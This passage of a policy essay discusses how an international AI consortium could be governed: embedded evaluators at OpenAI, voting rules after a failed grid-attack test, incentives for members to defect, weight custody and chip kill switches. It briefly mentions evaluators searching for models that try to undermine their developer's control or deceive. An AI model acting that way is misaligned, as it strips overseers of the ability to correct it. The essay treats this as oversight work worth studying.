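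OpenAI announced a more limited programme on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will study OpenAI's largest training run to date that used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

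Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the agreements fall short of this. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

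Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and explain how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but says it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

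A consortium should copy METR's access and its right to disclose redactions, but it couldn't simply replace METR's staff with government inspectors. A German inspector's government might also support a German AI company, and the inspector could take useful methods home. As with security tests, the consortium could pair inspectors from two countries, and it could bar them from joining a competing developer for a fixed period afterwards.

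The developer also shouldn't make the final decision on redactions. A panel from several members could decide what to leave out of the public report, while every government's cleared experts read the full version at the guarded site. The common budget should cover the inspectors' salaries, so that a member unhappy with their findings couldn't remove them by cutting off their pay. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

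### A failed test two weeks before release

In this invented case, seven countries, each with one vote, plan to release a model on 15 June. They have agreed to tolerate at most one success in 200 attempts to make the model attack a simulated power grid. On 1 June, testers report six successes. The engineers need six weeks to retrain the model and test it again, but several governments have already announced the release date.

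If each government independently has an 80 per cent chance of wanting to release on time, the chance of an on-time release depends heavily on the voting rule.

| Rule | Votes needed | Chance of release on time |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity to release | All seven for release | 21% |
| Majority vote | Four of seven for release | 97% |
| Unanimity to delay | All seven for delay | Over 99.99% |

A unanimity rule can be the strictest or the loosest, depending on what happens when members disagree. A founding agreement that required unanimity for "all major decisions" would be dangerously vague if it didn't say whether a model that failed a test would be withheld while members disagreed.

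A unanimity rule for releases protects a country that takes the risk more seriously than its partners, but it also lets any one member block every release. Brundage warns that a country with a secret AI project could use its votes to slow the consortium down while it caught up. For some decisions, he suggests using people chosen at random, who would have no stake in a rival project. They might be useful for deciding in advance how much risk to accept, but two weeks is very little time for them to understand a disputed test.

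Under majority rule, a member would need three allies to obstruct the project. CERN's Council uses simple majorities for many decisions, and Chatham House argues that giving each country one vote stops any single member from abusing its position. But majority rule would also let four governments embarrassed by a delay release the model over the objections of the three whose experts best understood the failed test.

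A single safety authority could order the delay on 1 June without waiting for seven governments to consult their ministers. Its head wouldn't have announced the release date and so would have less to lose by changing it. But one official can make a mistake or give in to pressure from the host government. The head might also be too cautious, since people would blame the authority for a harmful release more readily than for an unnecessary delay.

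The members could combine these rules. A failed test would automatically stop the release, and the safety authority could lift the stop after a successful retest. The governments could overrule the authority only with a large majority and published reasons. Requiring five votes out of seven would be weak protection, because under the same assumptions the governments would reach five votes 85 per cent of the time. Requiring six would reduce the figure to 58 per cent. Governments influence one another, so the real chance of an override could be higher. An independent team should therefore repeat the test before any vote.

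A six-week delay would do relatively little harm, because at the recent pace the frontier would advance only about 1.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in that time. If someone used the model to help attack a real power grid, the damage could be far greater.

But by 1 June, the consortium's own engineers might have been using the model for months. The safety authority should therefore be able to stop training and internal use as well as public release, and inspectors should be able to report problems directly to it. The authority could fully enforce these orders only if the members didn't already have their own copies of the weights.

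## Why members would stay, underdeliver or leave

A government with its own copy of the weights can ignore the safety authority and can leave the consortium without losing much. *Defection* includes leaving, withholding a promised contribution, and using shared results against the rules. A member will compare what it expects to gain by staying with what it could take with it and what an outsider might offer it to leave.

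### Four kinds of defection

| Kind | Example | What the member gains |
|---|---|---|
| Late or poor contributions | A government delivers half of its promised computing time | It saves money and keeps its vote |
| Withholding a part | A government won't switch on its data centre until it gets more votes | Concessions from the others |
| Leaving for a better offer | An ally accepts new data centres from the United States | More than it expected from the project |
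| Leaving with a copy | A government keeps the weights and develops them alone | Much of the benefit without the remaining cost |

Late contributions are probably the most likely problem, as they were at ITER. Departures are rare. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations. Governments carried out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave. Most use the threat to bargain. For example, in 2018 the United States threatened to quit the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs and stayed. About half of the countries that leave eventually return.

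These figures are only partly reassuring. Most of those organisations probably had no product that a departing member could copy. The same research also found that an organisation is more likely to collapse after losing a founding member, and every member of a new AI consortium would be a founder.

### When leaving pays

Suppose a member thinks the project has a 60 per cent chance of success, values success at 100 and still owes 20. Staying is worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40. If it leaves, it keeps a copy of the unfinished model, worth 30 to it, and gets benefits worth 15 from another government. Leaving is worth 45, so it leaves. If it would also forfeit a deposit of 10, leaving would be worth only 35, and it would stay. The money it has already spent doesn't affect the choice, because it can't recover that money either way.

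The member could also stay and deliver only half of what it owes. If this lowers the chance of success to 55 per cent, the member loses 5 in expected benefits but saves 10. Underdelivering is therefore worth 45 to the member, as much as leaving. Each of the other six members loses 5. If all seven do the same and the effects add up, the chance of success falls to 25 per cent and each member can expect 15 instead of 40.

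A member that supplies something unique can demand even more. If the project would fail without its part, and the other six have no copy of that part and no outside offers, they would each lose 40, so together they would do better to concede anything up to 240 than let it fail. A member with one of seven interchangeable data centres has much less bargaining power, since the others could finish the training run without it.

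### How the temptation grows

As the model nears completion, the remaining cost falls and success becomes more likely, but a copy also becomes more valuable. The table assumes that the outside offer stays at 15.

| Stage | Chance of success | Still owed | Value of a copy | Value of staying | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 30 | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| Halfway | 60% | 20 | 30 | 40 | 45 |
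| Nearly finished | 90% | 5 | 80 | 85 | 95 |

The deposit of 10 that kept the member in halfway through is barely enough at the end, when leaving and staying are both worth 85. If the member has no copy of the weights, leaving is worth only 15 at every stage, and the member's reason to stay grows steadily. Keeping the weights at one guarded site could therefore do more than a modest deposit to keep members in the consortium.

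If the member couldn't take a copy of the weights, it would need an outside offer of more than 20 to leave at the start, 40 halfway through and 85 near the end. A government that wants to break up the consortium should therefore make its offers early. The members need binding financial commitments at the beginning and tight control of the weights later.

Members also need a reason to stay once the model is finished. A member with a copy has little to gain by staying if the consortium plans to train only one model. If the consortium instead trains a better one every year, a departing member's copy soon becomes outdated.

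One departure can make others more likely. Suppose a member leaves halfway through, which lowers the chance of success to 50 per cent and leaves the other six to split its remaining costs. Staying is now worth about 27 to each of them, less than the 35 they would get by leaving and forfeiting a deposit of 10. A deposit of 20 would keep them in. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that withdrawals don't usually spread from country to country, but the members should still set the deposit high enough that the others would stay after one leaves.

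### What a departing member can take back

A government can withdraw a data centre on its own soil almost at once by ordering the operator to disconnect it. The government keeps the building and the chips, and can rent them out or use them to train its own models. If these uses are worth 25, they raise the value of leaving halfway through from 45 to 70. A government that contributes cash can refuse to pay the next instalment, but it cannot recover what the consortium has already spent on salaries.

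Computing time is easy to replace because a data centre can serve any AI project, but that also makes it easy for a member to withdraw its contribution and use it elsewhere. A magnet built for ITER has hardly any other use, so Japan would gain little by keeping one instead of delivering it.

The host of the largest site would have the most power. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht doubts that Anthropic could keep using its American computers if it moved to Europe, because the US government could restrict remote access. Any other host could restrict its partners' access in the same way.

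*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a technical remedy. Each chip would contain a small extra processor that needed regular signed permission from another party. Without that permission, the chip would slow down or stop. A departing member would then keep the chips it hosted but couldn't use them. But chip designers would need to develop this feature first, and the members would have to trust that the host couldn't disable it.

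### Making it expensive to leave

| Device | Defection it discourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Resources committed in advance | Leaving for a better offer | Parliaments have to pay before they see results |
| Forfeitable equity | Leaving early | Shares are worth little if the project is failing |
| Deposits | Late delivery and leaving | Someone has to hold the money where no member can seize it |
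| Access that ends on exit | Leaving for a better offer | It does nothing about a member with a copy |
| Duplicate suppliers | Withholding a part | They cost more and may spread secrets |
| Mutual dependence | Leaving | One member's failure hurts everyone |

Leicht suggests that members commit most of their money, staff and access to infrastructure in advance, so that a defector can't simply take them back. In the halfway example, suppose the member has already paid the remaining 20 into a trust. Staying is now worth 60, because the member owes nothing more, and leaving is still worth 45. This keeps the member in without a penalty. Leicht accepts that getting members to commit this much in advance would be politically difficult.

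He also proposes that governments own shares in the project and lose them if they leave early. Suppose shares account for 30 of the 100 that success is worth to a member. With a 60 per cent chance of success, keeping them would add 18 to the value of leaving, so it makes sense to take them away. But if the chance of success fell to 20 per cent, the shares would be worth only 6. The threat of losing them would then be weakest when the project most needed its members, whereas a cash deposit would keep its value.

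Deposits can also discourage late delivery if the consortium returns them in proportion to what each member supplies. In the earlier example, a member gained 5 by delivering half of what it owed, so to deter this, the consortium would have to keep more than 5 of that member's deposit.

If the model runs at a guarded site, the consortium can easily end a departing member's access at little expense. ITER's members keep their licences after leaving, but an AI consortium would have good reason to be less generous.

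Duplicate suppliers make a consortium's members less dependent on one another. A spare data centre limits the damage if a member leaves, but it also makes that member feel less needed and removes one reason for the others to treat it well. Mutual dependence helped keep Russia and the United States together on the space station, but it also gave each a way to stop the other. A consortium could have spare capacity for everything needed to train the model, while making members depend on one another for what they want afterwards, mainly access to the next model.

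### Offers from Washington

Leicht expects the United States to try to lure members away one at a time. It might offer Britain large investments in data centres and a broad exemption from export controls, possibly before Britain had joined. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would be reliable members because they need American security guarantees. He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia.

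The United States already has an alliance through which it could make such offers. According to Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica*, the members of this chip-supply alliance include Australia, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, while the EU and Canada are only guests. The United States also prefers to deal separately with important European countries, starting with the Netherlands. One of the three partners in Leicht's initial coalition has therefore already joined the alliance, as has an important EU country.

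An American offer could do damage even if nobody accepted it. Leicht expects the cost of the $500 billion project to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, according to Reed's summary of an interview with him. An offer that kept governments undecided for a year could therefore add about $200 billion.

Members may also want to leave for domestic reasons. Leicht thinks the original motive will fade while AI becomes less popular with voters. He budgets about $80 billion, 16 per cent of the total, for measures such as electricity subsidies and payments to regions that host data centres. He calls this "effectively a package of bribes", though he thinks governments could defend some of the spending on other grounds.

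#### Threatening the chip supply

Because the project would depend on American chips, Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If the United States cut off the chips, the coalition would restrict its exports of materials and equipment that American chip companies need. The most important of these exports are the Dutch company ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. If South Korea joined, the coalition could also withhold memory chips.

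The threat is partly aimed at Nvidia, which designs most of the chips the project would want. Nvidia needs a steady supply chain and likes having many customers, so Leicht hopes it would persuade the US government to keep allowing sales. The coalition would be asking the United States only to let existing trade continue, which is easier to grant than a new concession.

Leicht himself calls this "a highly risky bet", because it uses up influence that the coalition could have spent on securing access to American models. There are several other problems:

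- ASML sells only about forty EUV machines a year to a handful of markets, and using the threat might weaken its position, according to *The Limits of Leverage*.
- Tech Policy Press points out that the strategy assumes Europe can act as one on export controls. ASML's sales are almost entirely in Asia and the United States, so an embargo would hurt the company badly.
- Pressure could speed up the search for substitutes. China had reportedly built a prototype EUV machine by December 2025, although it wasn't commercially viable, as ORF Middle East notes.

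A halt to new deliveries would also take effect slowly. Chipmakers already have many of these machines, so it would mostly limit future growth unless ASML also stopped repairs. The United States, by contrast, could cut off the project's chips immediately. *Challenges to Chokepoints* adds that nobody has empirically tested how much influence middle powers can gain this way.

The shield also relies on the unity it is supposed to protect. If the Netherlands accepted an American offer, the coalition would lose both a member and its best threat. *The Future's Not Set* similarly argues that if a coalition pooled its strengths solely to bargain for access to American models, the United States could still pick off its members one by one.

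In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht would rather use the same industries to build mutual dependence with the United States. Each country in the alliance would supply something the Americans need and take a close part in American AI in return. For most governments this is much cheaper than a separate project, and any consortium that excludes the United States has to compete with it.

### Benefits in return for restraint

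Belfield proposes a consortium led by the United States, which would turn the most dangerous outside bidder into a partner. Under an accompanying Secure Chips Agreement, countries would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that accepted common safety rules and monitoring. The consortium would eventually get first claim on each new generation of chips, then sell or transfer the older ones to licensed organisations in member countries.

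A company could legally train a rival frontier model, but it would struggle to buy enough of the best chips. Members would share the finished model through a central service or licensed copies.

Members would have to keep renewing their access, which would discourage them from leaving. Belfield notes that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because newer ones make them outdated within months or years. A country that left with a copy of the weights would have this year's model but might be unable to train the next one. This penalty would grow over time, unlike the loss of a deposit.

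But it wouldn't restrain the United States. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions after consulting its allies, who could object or leave. They might also threaten to build their own project with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, but Belfield doubts that East Asian governments would risk losing American military protection. After the export order of June 2026, allies would probably want more than a right to be consulted.

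Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tries to bind the United States as well. The United States would have 52 per cent of the equity, but major decisions, such as releasing the weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the nine founding members. The proposal includes several other safeguards:

- Half of the computing would be outside the United States.
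- All the founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres.
- Nobody could decrypt the weights unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

The kill switches are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it succeeds. But if any founder could use them alone, nine governments could each stop the project and demand concessions. Requiring several founders to act together would be safer.

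Members would also need the project's permission to train any model using more than 10²⁷ computing operations. Countries outside the project that accepted the same limit could earn benefits, including cheap access to models and part of a 10 per cent equity share. They would therefore have something to lose, unlike non-members under most consortium plans.

Such limits might loosen over time, as they did at Intelsat, the satellite consortium. In the early 1960s, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but didn't have the technology, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). They accepted interim agreements that did not allow separate regional systems. The permanent agreements of 1973 created a procedure for approving such systems, and by the 1980s they were competing with Intelsat. The restriction held while members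 had no good alternative, which suggests that an AI consortium's limits would weaken as chips and skills spread.

### Allies or rivals

In a consortium that included both the United States and China, an outside offer would matter little to either country, but both have the companies and chips to put a stolen copy to immediate use. Suppose a copy were worth 60 to China halfway through the project, twice as much as to the member in the earlier example. Even with no outside offer, keeping China in would take a deposit of more than 20, and it is hard to think of anyone both governments would trust to hold the money. Belfield rejects a joint US–China project as "neither feasible nor desirable", largely because of the risk of espionage and theft.

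Rivals can still cooperate if they fear the same disaster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Suppose their profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both raced and by 6 per cent if both kept pace with safety research. Both would do better by keeping pace if racing carried an effective disaster risk of more than 4 per cent a year.

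That doesn't guarantee restraint, because each company may gain by racing while the other holds back. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, either racing or restraint can last when the risk is intermediate, and only restraint can last when it is high. Restraint is harder to sustain if the companies can hide new capabilities for a while, since a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

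*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that an agreement's stability depends on how much the first defector gains. If both sides keep their own laboratories and verify each other's behaviour, either can defect suddenly, but the other can respond as soon as it notices. If one side left a joint laboratory with the only working copy of the model, the other might have nothing to respond with.

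Rivals would therefore probably keep an agreement to limit and inspect their own projects more reliably than they would share a laboratory. Allies are more likely to sustain a joint project, as long as the United States takes part or at least doesn't work against it.

The American and Chinese governments have so far attempted much less than either. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

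After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work. Governments that haven't settled how to verify a promise about their own weapons are far from trusting each other with shared model weights.
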